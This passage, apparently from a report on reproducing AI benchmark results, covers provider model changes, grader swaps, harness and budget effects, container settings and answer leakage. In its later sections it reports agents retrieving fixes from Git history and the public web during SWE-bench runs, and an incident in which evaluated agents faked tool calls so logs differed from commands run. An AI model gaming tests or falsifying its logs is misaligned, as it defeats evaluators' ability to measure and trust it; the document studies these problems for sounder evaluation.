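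The low cost let the team check 189 real endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. It found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, but no provider confirmed any of them. The team contacted four providers. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

All but three of the 37 changes affected open-weight models. Most of the endpoints served such models, which explains only part of the difference. From the paper's counts, hosts of open-weight models averaged about 1.1 changes per endpoint per year. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together averaged about 0.3, but that figure is based on only three changes. The team detected no changes at OpenAI's own endpoints, including an endpoint for a dated snapshot of GPT-4o that it followed from June to December 2025.

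The main limitation is that many providers do not return log-probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter did. Providers can also interfere with the test, deliberately or not. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which rules out the cheap one-token request there. A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognize the probe and return stored log-probabilities.

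A detected change may also make no difference to a benchmark. One of the 37 appears to have been a superficial change in how the host converted tokens to text. But the method would miss a host lowering its output limit, which could cut off long answers without affecting the first token. For the coding agent, it would make sense to combine log-probability tracking, where the provider allows it, with a few fixed problems that need long answers.

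All three methods need a reference from the time of the original test, or a trusted local copy of the weights. A team that starts in December cannot find out whether a closed model has changed since September unless somebody saved its responses in September. The company could include such responses in its specification for a few cents. Cryptography offers a stronger guarantee in principle, because a provider can prove that a particular model produced a particular output. However, one technique takes several minutes to generate a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model, and an alternative that needs less computation still requires the provider's cooperation.

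### When the grader is the model that disappears

Benchmarks that use a language model as the grader depend on access to two models, the one being tested and the grader. The original graders for MentalChat16K, a benchmark of mental-health conversations, included GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro. Their providers later withdrew both models, so Sprigler and colleagues substituted GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and had them grade the same responses.

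The new graders gave the same answers lower scores on nearly every measure. Scores for empathy and active listening fell the most, while those for safety changed less. A reader who compared the old and new scores without knowing that the graders had been replaced would have concluded that the tested models had become worse at supporting people.

A newer grader may be no more accurate than an older one. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested successive versions of several model families as graders of search results and found no consistent evidence that newer versions were better. Some families improved steadily, and others fluctuated from one version to the next.

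Rankings may change less than scores when the grader changes. Sprigler's team asked a range of graders to rate the empathy of answers from three models and from human respondents. Every grader ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first and the humans last, and only the middle two sometimes swapped places. This evidence is limited because the ranking had only four entries, and models of similar quality would probably swap more often. A team that has to replace a grader should regrade every system in the comparison. If the old grader is still available for a few weeks, the team can run both graders on the same outputs and measure the difference.

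### Failed reproductions and expired findings

When the original model is gone, a team may run the same test on a current one. In *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), Owen Queen and James Zou retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Zou also co-wrote the 2023 ChatGPT study. For each finding, they used the same setup for all the models and fitted a trend line to the size of the effect.

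They called a finding expired if, by September 2026, the trend had fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. By that standard, 22 of the 50 findings (44%) had expired. Another 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had become stronger. Most of the expired findings were about mistakes that newer models no longer make, such as miscounting letters or overlooking facts in the middle of a long text. Findings about preferences and judgment lasted better. Models' tendency to favor their own outputs when grading was one of the three that had become stronger.

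In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews. They looked up every work it cited and found that 55% of the citations were fake. Queen and Zou later sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and found that these models rarely invented citations.

Queen and Zou's retest shows that Walters and Wilder's finding no longer describes current models, but the finding could still have been entirely correct about GPT-3.5. To cast doubt on their figure, someone would have to run GPT-3.5 on the same prompts and find far fewer fake citations, which would be a failed reproduction. The 44% is therefore not the share of published findings that were wrong. It also may not be typical of all findings about language models, since developers have most reason to fix well-known failures.

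*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) uses the term "claim currency" for how well evidence still supports a conclusion after models and tools have changed. Much depends on the conclusion's wording. A claim about a specific model and year, such as "GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its citations in 2023," does not go out of date the way a general claim like "language models invent most of their citations" does. An old result can remain the best available evidence about the system the researchers tested.

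When the claim is that a model can do something, testing a newer model is more likely to produce a false confirmation. Suppose the company has withdrawn the September 2 snapshot, and the second team runs its successor and gets 70%. That matches the original result, but if the successor is the better model, a correct test of the original might have given only 60%.

### Preparing for the model to disappear

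Naming a dated snapshot is the easiest precaution, and monitoring by Chauvin's team gives some reason to think that OpenAI's snapshots stay fixed. But outsiders usually have to trust the provider on this. Sarkar, for example, acknowledges that the study could not verify which weights had produced the responses it received. Teams also can't use a snapshot once the provider has retired it.

The company could also run its harness with an open-weight model and publish that score next to its own, with checksums for the files. Suppose the comparison model solved 55% of the problems. After the company withdraws its snapshot, a second team can still download the comparison model and run it. If that team also gets 55%, the harness, the containers and the tests probably work as described. This does not confirm the 70% result, but it removes several possible sources of error. Blankvoort argues that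 researchers should use only open models wherever possible. That is reasonable for studying how language models behave in general, but a claim about a closed model needs a test of that model.

Saved outputs are probably the most valuable thing a team can leave behind. Sarkar had kept 293 raw outputs, and most of the analyses could be redone from them after the models were no longer available. Sarkar says half the paper would have been impossible to check with only summary tables. The company could publish all 2,500 patches from its five runs on the 500 problems. Anyone could then run the benchmark's tests on them to confirm the 70% result without access to the model, and could also look for patches that passed by cheating.

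The patches were not proof that the September 2 snapshot had written them, or that it would do as well again. Copyright can be another obstacle. Bae and colleagues released their model outputs but had to mask passages where a model had copied the source text, so nobody can use the public files to recalculate one of their translation scores for 189 of the records.

The remaining option is for developers to preserve old models. Anthropic, for example, said in November 2025 that it would keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Those models could be made available again, but a second team cannot use weights that sit in storage. It needs a working endpoint, or a way to request one, with the same settings as before. Blankvoort observes that keeping old models running goes against developers' business interests, so a promise of access probably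 needs a time limit. The limit would need to be generous. *When Technology Outruns Science* found a median age of 474 days, so access that ended one year after a model's release would run out before the typical paper about it appeared.

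## Choosing the agent software and the budget

Once the second team has access to the right snapshot, it has to choose a harness and a budget. The company specified version 2.3 of its own harness, one attempt per problem, and a limit of 2 million tokens and 60 minutes. A team that changes the harness or the budget is testing a different claim, even with the same model and the same 500 problems.

### What the harness does during a task

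For each bug, the harness builds a prompt from its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the text of the issue. The model returns a tool call, such as a command that searches the code for a function name. The harness runs the command in the container, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back, because the model retains nothing between calls. This can repeat more than a hundred times before the model submits a patch or the agent reaches a limit.

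Harnesses differ a great deal in their instructions and tools. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, the open-source product OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a command line. The instructions and tool descriptions took up about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. Extra tools did not necessarily help. With either the file-editing tools or the command line removed from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 solved within one problem of its usual total on a set of 45 hard problems.

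A harness's tools matter more when the tasks require them. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a varied set of tasks. Agents timed out on 42% of the tasks in Terminus-2, another harness with only a command line, and on 26% in products such as Claude Code. The researchers attribute part of the gap to Terminus-2's lack of image and web tools.

The conversation grows with every step and may eventually exceed the context window, the most text the model can take in at once. At that point mini-SWE-agent ends the attempt. Claude Code and OpenCode use compaction, which shortens the older parts of the conversation so the agent can continue.

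*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one harness on 169 problems from SWE-bench Verified, with a small context window of 20,480 tokens. The first kept the full conversation and stopped when the window was full. The second shortened old tool outputs and warned the model when the agent kept repeating a failing command. The same model solved 43 problems with the first and 72 with the second. With a window of 262,144 tokens, the two results were close. Lewis tested the changes together, so the study does not show how much each one contributed.

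Small rules about retries can also affect the score. Providers limit the length of a single reply, and Qwen3.8-27B sometimes reached that limit in Liu and Han's tests. Claude Code then asked the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended with a cut-off reply, and 33 of them failed. The model solved 70% of 445 problems in OpenCode, compared with 78% in Claude Code and 79% in mini-SWE-agent. The cut-off replies are the likely cause of OpenCode's lower score, although the improvement in a follow-up test with a higher limit could be due to chance.

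### Which harness to use

The second team can use the company's original harness, one standard harness for every model, or the best harness it can find for each model.

The original harness is the right choice for a reproduction because using it tests whether the company reported its result accurately. The team needs version 2.3, not the current version. Liu and Han cite research showing that popular harnesses have more than two releases a day.

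A standard harness suits a controlled comparison. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026), a benchmark of data science tasks, used one harness for ten models. Harnesses differ in how they edit files, retry commands and handle failures, and a reader could mistake the effects of these differences for differences between models. Epoch AI adds that customizing the harness for each model risks tuning it to the benchmark.

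The best available harness suits a claim about what a model can do under strong elicitation. The result describes the model and harness together, so comparing two such results means comparing whole systems.

The main objection to a standard harness is that it can understate what a model can do. OpenAI gives the example of GPT-5.5, which did better on its cyber ranges (simulated networks where an agent has to complete a long series of steps) when the harness used compaction. Running every model in a harness without compaction would treat them equally but underestimate GPT-5.5.

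A standard harness can also suit some models better than others. Shi and colleagues ran nine models on Harbor-Index, a set of 82 difficult tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 28.0% in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and 19.5% in Terminus-2. GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, passed 8.5% in Claude Code and 9.8% in Terminus-2. GPT-5.5 led by 19.5 points when each model ran in a commercial product, but by only 9.7 points when both ran in Terminus-2. These figures are rough because each agent had one attempt per task. Switching harnesses changed GPT-5.5's result by seven tasks and GLM 5.2's by one.

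Some evaluators accept an underestimate to keep results comparable. AISI uses a simple harness and a cap of 2.5 million tokens when it estimates time horizons on its cybersecurity tasks, and acknowledges that both lower the models' success rates. Without the cap, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

A team with enough money can avoid relying on a single harness. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) recommend running at least two models in at least two harnesses, with everything else fixed. OpenAI suggests Codex as a possible shared harness for coding agents, but a team comparing OpenAI's models with a rival's should probably include a harness that neither company made.

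### How much the harness matters

Studies seem to disagree about how much the harness affects scores. Epoch AI's figures for SWE-bench Verified suggest a large effect, up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Zhang and colleagues argue that among closely matched models the harness often matters more than the model. They ran three models in three harnesses, from minimal to elaborate, on 100 problems from the same benchmark. Changing the harness for a given model moved the score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved it by only 2.5 to 5.

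Shi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They ran eight models on 54 benchmarks through the evaluation framework Harbor, testing each model in both Terminus-2 and its developer's own harness. The range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of harness effects.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Shi's models ranged from the small, cheap GPT-5 nano to Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated model effects differed by up to 0.451 and the harness effects by up to 0.087. But the estimates for the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google differed by at most 0.106, only slightly more than the harness effects did. Zhang's team deliberately chose three models that were close together on a leaderboard, so model effects were likely to be small. Both results can therefore be right. Replacing a weak model with a strong one usually affects the score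 more than changing the harness does, but the harness can determine which of two leading models scores higher.

The other part of the explanation is that an average can hide large effects. The score of model *m* in harness *h* can be written as

*s*(*m*, *h*) = *μ* + *α*ₘ + *β*ₕ + *γ*ₘₕ

where *μ* is the overall average, *αₘ* is the effect of the model and *βₕ* is the effect of the harness. The last term, *γₘₕ*, is the interaction, which is what a particular pairing gains or loses beyond those two effects.

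Suppose model A scores 70% in harness X and 60% in harness Y, while model B scores 60% in X and 70% in Y. Both harnesses average 65%, so the average harness effect is zero. Yet switching harnesses changes each model's score by 10 points, entirely because of the interaction between model and harness.

Shi and colleagues' regression adjusts for the difficulty of each benchmark but has no interaction term. It estimates a single effect for each harness, so gains in some pairings can cancel losses in others. Each developer's harness ran only that developer's models, so the study cannot show whether Codex is a better harness in general or only for GPT models.

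A harness effect measured with one model, or on one set of tasks, may not apply to another. In Liu and Han's results, no two harnesses differed by more than 1.5 points when averaged over seven models on the 45 hard problems. But with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set of problems, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the others. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hard problems, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

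Chance and setup errors can make harness effects look larger than they are. When Liu and Han reran the same model in the same harness, the outcome typically changed on 13% of the hard problems. Outcomes typically changed on the same share when they switched the harness, and on 26% when they switched the model. Zhang's team reports that two models swapped rank in six of nine comparisons between harnesses, but three of those reversals depend on a gap of half a point, which is one attempt out of 200. Liu and Han also cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A team that gets a very low score in an unfamiliar harness should first check its connection to the benchmark.

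The second team therefore can't explain its own result by citing a typical harness effect from the literature. If it gets 60% in its own harness, it should run the September 2 snapshot several times in both harnesses to see whether the 10-point gap appears there too. Such a gap is possible, but Liu and Han's results suggest it would be unusual for a leading model. Claude Opus 5.5's scores on 391 problems differed by only about 2 points across the three harnesses.

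### How the budget changes the score

The harness affects how far a budget goes. In Liu and Han's tests, the most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with another. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens despite having the shortest instructions, because the model took an average of 141 steps in it, compared with 104 in Claude Code. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports a 40-fold gap in tokens per solved task across three harnesses and two models, although pass rates differed by no more than 8 points. A cap of 2 million tokens could therefore stop many attempts in one harness and hardly any in another.

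Larger token budgets can raise scores a lot. OpenAI cites a test in which AISI increased the budget on a cyber range from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering benchmarks by about 25%.

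Larger token budgets help most on long tasks, which need more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on tasks that take a human a minute, millions on tasks that take an hour and billions on tasks that take a week. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. For current frontier models, AISI's estimate of the time horizon on cybersecurity tasks rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. AISI also found that newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones, so a low cap can hide progress between generations.

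A larger budget does not always help. Every model AISI tested on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. In *TML-bench*, average performance rose as the time limit increased from 4 to 20 minutes, but 17 of the 40 individual curves fell at some point. Pinchuk also gave the agents different instructions at different limits, so the extra time may not account for all the improvement.

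The rules for using the budget also affect the score. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI's technical paper on this work, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let agents submit up to 999 answers in a single attempt. In one condition, the agents learned whether each answer was correct, and the attempt ended at the first fully correct one. In the other, they got no feedback on correctness. Repeated submissions improved performance on all five benchmarks where the team studied them, and feedback helped most on two of the five. Results from either condition aren't comparable with the company's 70%, because the company's agent submits one patch and never learns the result of the hidden tests.

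### Reporting a score at several budgets

A single score gives no indication of whether the agent had nearly reached its limit or was still improving. A curve of score against budget does, and a team can often draw one from a single set of runs:

1. Set the cap as high as the team can afford.
2. For every solved problem, record how many tokens the agent had used when it submitted the successful patch.
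3. For each smaller budget *b*, calculate *S*(*b*), the number of attempts that succeeded within *b* tokens divided by the total number of attempts.
4. Plot *S*(*b*) with the budget on a logarithmic scale, and mark the budget in the original claim.

This shortcut works only if the agent would have behaved the same way under a smaller cap. In Harbor-Index, for example, the instructions include the time limit, and an agent given a shorter one may work differently. In such cases the team needs separate runs at each budget.

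The team should also report the cost per success, which is the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a user needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so the expected cost is *c*/*p*. Over a whole benchmark, the same calculation gives the total bill divided by the number of solved problems, with the cost of failures included. With invented figures, the second team's report might look like this:

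| Token cap per problem | Problems solved | Average cost per attempt | Cost per success | Cost of each additional success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 63% | $1.26 | $2.00 | – |
| 2 million | 70% | $2.10 | $3.00 | $12 |
| 4 million | 74% | $3.33 | $4.50 | $31 |
| 8 million | 75% | $5.25 | $7.00 | $192 |

The last column is the increase in cost per attempt divided by the increase in the success rate. At 2 million tokens the agent is still improving, so the company's 70% is a lower bound on what the system can do. By 8 million the curve is nearly flat, and each additional solution is expensive.

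Cost per success can change which setup looks better. Based on Shi and colleagues' figures, GLM 5.2 cost about $29 per solved task in Claude Code and $6.50 in Terminus-2, though how the team accessed the model may have inflated the Claude Code cost. The measure is also useful when success rates are low. An agent that costs $20 per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time costs $400 per success on average. OpenAI notes that such an agent may still matter in practice if an attacker can afford repeated attempts.

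### What to record about the harness

The company's specification described its harness in one line. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, propose a fuller record that works for any product. It starts with the harness's name, its exact release and the model version, and then describes eight components. For version 2.3, again with invented details, the entries might be:

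| Component | Entry |
|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | One agent with no helpers; stops when it submits a patch or reaches a limit |
| Context and memory | Full conversation up to 150,000 tokens, then a summary by the model; no memory between problems |
| Tools | Command line and file editor, with their exact descriptions |
| Operational knowledge | One file of standing instructions, with its hash |
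| Sandboxing | One container per problem; no network access except to the model |
| Permissions | All commands run without approval |
| Verification and logging | The agent can run the project's existing tests; the harness saves every command and output |
| Runtime | Three retries after a server error; one request to continue a cut-off reply; 60 minutes |

The entries on context and runtime would let a second team spot the differences that mattered in Lewis's tests and in OpenCode. There should also be entries for the token cap, the number of attempts and any feedback the agent receives.

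A description of the release may not be enough, because some agents can edit their own instructions, tools or permissions while they work. Gertler and colleagues therefore also ask for the configuration at the start of each run, a log of every important change and who authorized it, and the configuration at the end. In their example, based on Claude Code's documentation, the product does not produce these records itself, and an evaluator could reconstruct only part of them from logs.

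The agent should not be able to write to the log. Gertler and colleagues cite an investigation of a July 2026 incident at OpenAI in which agents under evaluation faked tool calls so that the recorded commands differed from the ones they ran. The investigators found such fakes in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

Companies may object that a full record reveals trade secrets. Under the proposal, they could keep source code and prompts private, publish hashes of the files, and show the files to an authorized checker. The checker could then confirm which harness produced the 70%, but other teams still couldn't run it.

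## Rebuilding the test environment

The second team now has the September 2 snapshot and version 2.3 of the harness, but it still has to rebuild the test environment. It can get the same files and installed software by using the dataset and container identifiers in the company's specification. Those identifiers don't determine how much memory each container gets or what happens when a container runs out, and a difference in either can change the score.

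### How a task is packaged

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent task to a timed exam. Each task has an instruction, an environment, a known correct solution, a test that grades the result, and an allowance of processors, memory and time.

The environment usually comes as a container image, a read-only snapshot of the files and installed software. Images consist of layers, so tasks can share the parts they have in common. Epoch AI explains that SWE-bench builds its images in three stages: a base system, the libraries a project needs, and the code for one problem. The 850 images for the web framework Django share only 12 sets of libraries.

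For each attempt, the evaluation framework should start a fresh container from the image and delete it afterward. The company's five runs of 500 problems would take 2,500 containers. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) counts the files, caches and stand-in services present at the start as part of the agent's input. If a team reused its containers, an agent could find files left over from an earlier attempt, and the five runs would no longer be independent.

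The package also needs rules for network access. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a setup with no network access. That setup would not work for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, because some of them require the agent to download software.

A team can share an environment as a finished image or as a Dockerfile, the list of commands that builds the image. Rebuilding from a Dockerfile can produce a different image, because a command such as "install the requests library" fetches the newest version available that day unless the author has pinned it by specifying an exact version. In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) took 5,298 builds that had worked in 2023 and repeated them less than two years later. Only 72% still produced an image. The researchers could compare the installed packages with those in the original image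 for 1,096 of these, and 70 had the same version of every package. In half of the images, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version.

Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, had even less success, building images from only 56% of 2,000 code repositories that contained a Dockerfile. That sample was not limited to Dockerfiles known to have worked before. Of these images, 2.7% were bit-for-bit identical when rebuilt with default settings. This is a much stricter standard than a benchmark needs, since a different timestamp inside a file rarely affects whether an agent can fix a bug.

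Malka and colleagues found that recommended practices, including pinning, explained only a small part of the differences in how well images could be rebuilt. The second team should therefore download the company's finished images rather than rebuild them, and check each one's digest, which works like a checksum. But somebody has to store these large images, and each usually runs on only one type of processor.

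### What still differs between two machines

A container shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine it runs on, so its behavior can depend on that machine. Poolside, a company that develops coding models, describes two examples in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). One task in SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of bug-fixing problems in nine programming languages, failed every time on Poolside's machines because their kernel did not send a signal that one of the project's tests expected when a connection closed. Another task froze because its threads were competing for processor time.

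The company that hosts the containers can also affect results. Buchanan and colleagues note that container services differ in how they separate files, enforce memory limits and connect the agent's container to the grader. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, report that 3 of the 731 problems in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified, always fail on Amazon's container service. They also warn that running many tasks on one machine divides its network bandwidth. Downloads then take longer, which leaves the agent less time to work.

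Some tasks depend on resources outside the machine. Eight of the SWE-bench Verified problems contact the public website httpbin.org, which can return errors under heavy load, so Poolside ran its own copy of the service next to the containers. Another problem has a test that fetches a page from w3.org, which now refuses the request, so Poolside changed the test to allow for the refusal. These repairs are sensible, but if only some teams make them, teams will be running slightly different benchmarks under the same name.

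### How memory limits change a score

The most detailed experiment on machine settings is Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026. Anthropic had run Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own cluster and could not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of the tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

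Terminal-Bench specifies how much memory and processor capacity each task should have. Container software takes two numbers: a guaranteed allocation, which the machine reserves for the container, and a kill limit, above which the machine shuts the container down. Anthropic had set both to the specified amount. A hypothetical task with both set to 4 GB would end as soon as the agent's software briefly needed 4.1 GB, even if it used 2 GB the rest of the time. The leaderboard ran on a service that allowed such spikes.

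Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement of the specified resources to no cap at all. It kept the model, the harness and the tasks the same. The published figures for three of the settings give the main result:

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| As specified, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
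| Up to three times the specification | 2.1% | No significant change (*p* = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 percentage points higher (*p* < 0.01) |

Extra memory, up to three times the specification, mainly made the test more reliable. Fewer containers crashed, but the score barely changed because most of the agents that had crashed were not on track to solve their tasks anyway.

Beyond the threefold setting, extra memory made the test easier. Removing the cap reduced errors by another 1.6 points but raised successes by almost 4, so fewer crashes cannot explain the whole gain. Agents could now use approaches that need a lot of memory. For example, one task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models start by installing a large set of data science packages. This works with a generous memory limit, but under a tight one the agent runs out of memory before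 it has written any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which takes far less memory. The memory limit therefore affects which of these models scores higher.

Scores still differed by almost 2 points across resource settings below threefold. A real difference of that size could be hard to distinguish from noise, so finding "no significant change" does not prove that resources have no effect in that range. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction in several of its own models but did not rigorously test models from other companies.

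Anthropic also tested the effect of memory on SWE-bench, using 227 problems with ten attempts at each. Scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the usual memory. Anthropic does not report a significance test for this gap, and some of it may be chance. A small effect makes sense for these tasks because fixing a bug in an existing project usually takes less memory than compiling a compiler. If the second team gets 64% where the company reported 70%, memory alone is unlikely to be the reason.

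Anthropic recommends specifying both a guaranteed allocation and a kill limit for each task, with the limit far enough above the allocation to absorb spikes. To choose the gap, a team runs the benchmark at several kill limits and picks one that keeps the score within noise of the score under strict enforcement. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, this limit was three times the specification, and Anthropic also used it when it published a score for Claude Opus 4.6. With only a few runs, however, nearly every difference is within noise, so a careless team could justify a very generous limit. Anthropic advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points until both teams have documented and matched their settings.

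Time limits can affect scores more than memory limits. When Gupta and colleagues removed both limits from Terminal-Bench 2.0, scores rose by anywhere from under 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.0 to about 12 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash scored within a point of each other with the limits in place, but GPT-5.2 led by 8 points once they were removed. Buchanan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2 at the standard time limit, mainly because Terminus-2 was slower. Most of this gap disappeared when they allowed up to 32 times as long. Poolside gave every task three hours, 32 processors and 48 GB of memory, so its Terminal-Bench scores are not directly comparable with those obtained under the benchmark's own limits.

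### Answers left inside the container

A test environment can also contain the answer. SWE-bench draws its tasks from software projects that use Git, a program that stores every version of their code, including the ones with the fixes. Setting the files back to the version before a fix doesn't delete the later versions, so unless someone removes them, an agent can list them with one command and display the fix with another.

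At its release, the 40-billion-parameter model IQuest-Coder beat much larger models on SWE-bench. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, a developer known as Xeophon then found that the test environment contained the code's complete history, including later fixes, and that the model had read solutions from it. The technology blog aicybr reports in *IQuest-Coder-V1* that the model's developer blamed outdated images of the test environment, repeated the test in the official environment and lowered the score from 81.4% to 76.2%, a difference of 26 problems out of 500.

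Another team with the same outdated images could have reproduced the 81.4%. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed later history from the official images, but saved copies of the old ones still contain the leak. The second team therefore has good reason to inspect the contents of the company's images as well as check their digests.

Gupta and colleagues measured how much such a leak raises scores. They ran models on SWE-bench Pro in its public containers, which still held later history, and again in cleaned containers with identical working files. Neither version had internet access. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 57.5% to 50.6%, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost between 3 and 4 points. Ten other closed models moved by about a point or less, which could be chance. The open-weight model Qwen3-Coder Next dropped from 57.8% to 43.4%, going from level with Opus 4.6 to 7 points behind it.

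The effect depends on whether an agent looks at the history. When the researchers told Qwen3.6 27B to consult the history before editing any file, the model scored 66.8%, compared with 49.7% in the cleaned containers. Reading a project's history is good practice in ordinary programming, but a harness that recommends it in its standing instructions could turn a harmless leak into one that raises scores substantially.

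### Answers on the web

An agent with internet access can look up the fix on the project's own website. Cursor, which sells a coding agent, tested how often this happens and published the results on its website in Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. A second model reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro without being shown which had passed. It judged that the agent had found the fix on the public web in 57% of the attempts and in the Git history in 9%. Of the successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the answer. One agent found a copy of the benchmark online, including the hidden tests.

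Cursor then repeated the benchmarks in a stricter environment. It replaced each project's history with a single starting version and restored the original only for grading. It also blocked all network traffic except to an approved list of sites that distribute software packages.

| Benchmark | Model | Standard | Strict | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
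| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

The words in parentheses are reasoning-effort settings. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, scored higher than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 in the standard environment but lower than both in the strict one.

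Cursor competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models it tested, and the post recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. Cursor therefore has a commercial interest in readers distrusting public benchmarks. But its own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, a result a company would not invent to promote itself. An independent team would still need to repeat the comparison.

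The drops in score measure cheating only approximately, partly because the strict environment also removed web documentation and the project's earlier history, which a programmer may legitimately use. An agent may also look up an answer it does not need. If Opus 4.8 had failed every problem for which it retrieved the fix, its score would have fallen from 87% to about 32%. It fell only to 73%, so the model could apparently solve most of those problems by itself.

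The two studies also disagree about Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. Gupta and colleagues found that its score fell by almost 7 points when they removed only the later history, while Jain reports a drop of less than 1 point from removing both history and web access. Different harnesses and instructions are the most likely explanation. Jain says the size of the gap depends on the prompt, and that telling a model to keep working without stopping made it try to find the answer more often.

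The company in the running example allows no web access, which closes the larger of the two routes. If a team has to allow some downloads, even an approved site can leak. For instance, a site that distributes software packages may offer a later release of the project that the agent is supposed to repair.

### Replacing the live web with a frozen collection

Testing a claim about web research requires access to the web. If a company says that its agent answers 60% of a set of difficult questions by searching online, a second team cannot rerun that test exactly, even with the same model and harness. Pages change or disappear, search engines update their indexes and rankings, and sites block automated visitors or limit how many requests they accept. Some questions may have new answers. Others become easier because somebody has published the benchmark. Evaluators therefore have to keep updating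 their list of blocked sites, as Epoch AI points out in *Why benchmarking is hard*, and two teams with different lists give their agents different tests.

Saving the pages that the first agent visited solves only part of the problem, because a second agent will probably run different searches and visit pages that weren't saved.

A frozen collection goes further by replacing the web with a fixed set of documents:

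1. For each question, the builders save the documents that contain the evidence for the answer.
2. They add many other documents, including some that look relevant but do not help, so that finding the evidence takes some skill.
3. They build a search index over the collection and fix the version of the search software.
4. They replace the harness's web tools with a tool that searches and opens only these documents.

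In a shared test environment, every team can give its agent the same documents, and the same query returns the same results. When an agent fails, researchers can also see whether it never found the right document or misread it.

Buchanan and colleagues describe freezing an environment as trading realism for reproducibility. An agent in a frozen collection cannot follow links to unsaved pages, fill in forms or check current news. Because the builders chose the documents with the answers in mind, the collection always contains the evidence. On the real web, an agent also has to recognize when the evidence is missing. The search tool may be better or worse than a commercial search engine, and copyright may prevent the builders from sharing some of the pages.

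A score from a frozen collection is therefore evidence only of how well the agent finds and uses information in that collection, and can't confirm the 60% score from the live web. A team could run the agent on both the frozen collection and the live web in the same week to measure the gap, although it may differ for another agent or a few months later. For a claim that depends on the live web, the first team should at least save the date, the list of blocked sites, every query its agent made and every page it opened.

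### Checks before the first scored run

The second team can find many faults in a rebuilt environment before it runs the company's model on any of the 500 problems.

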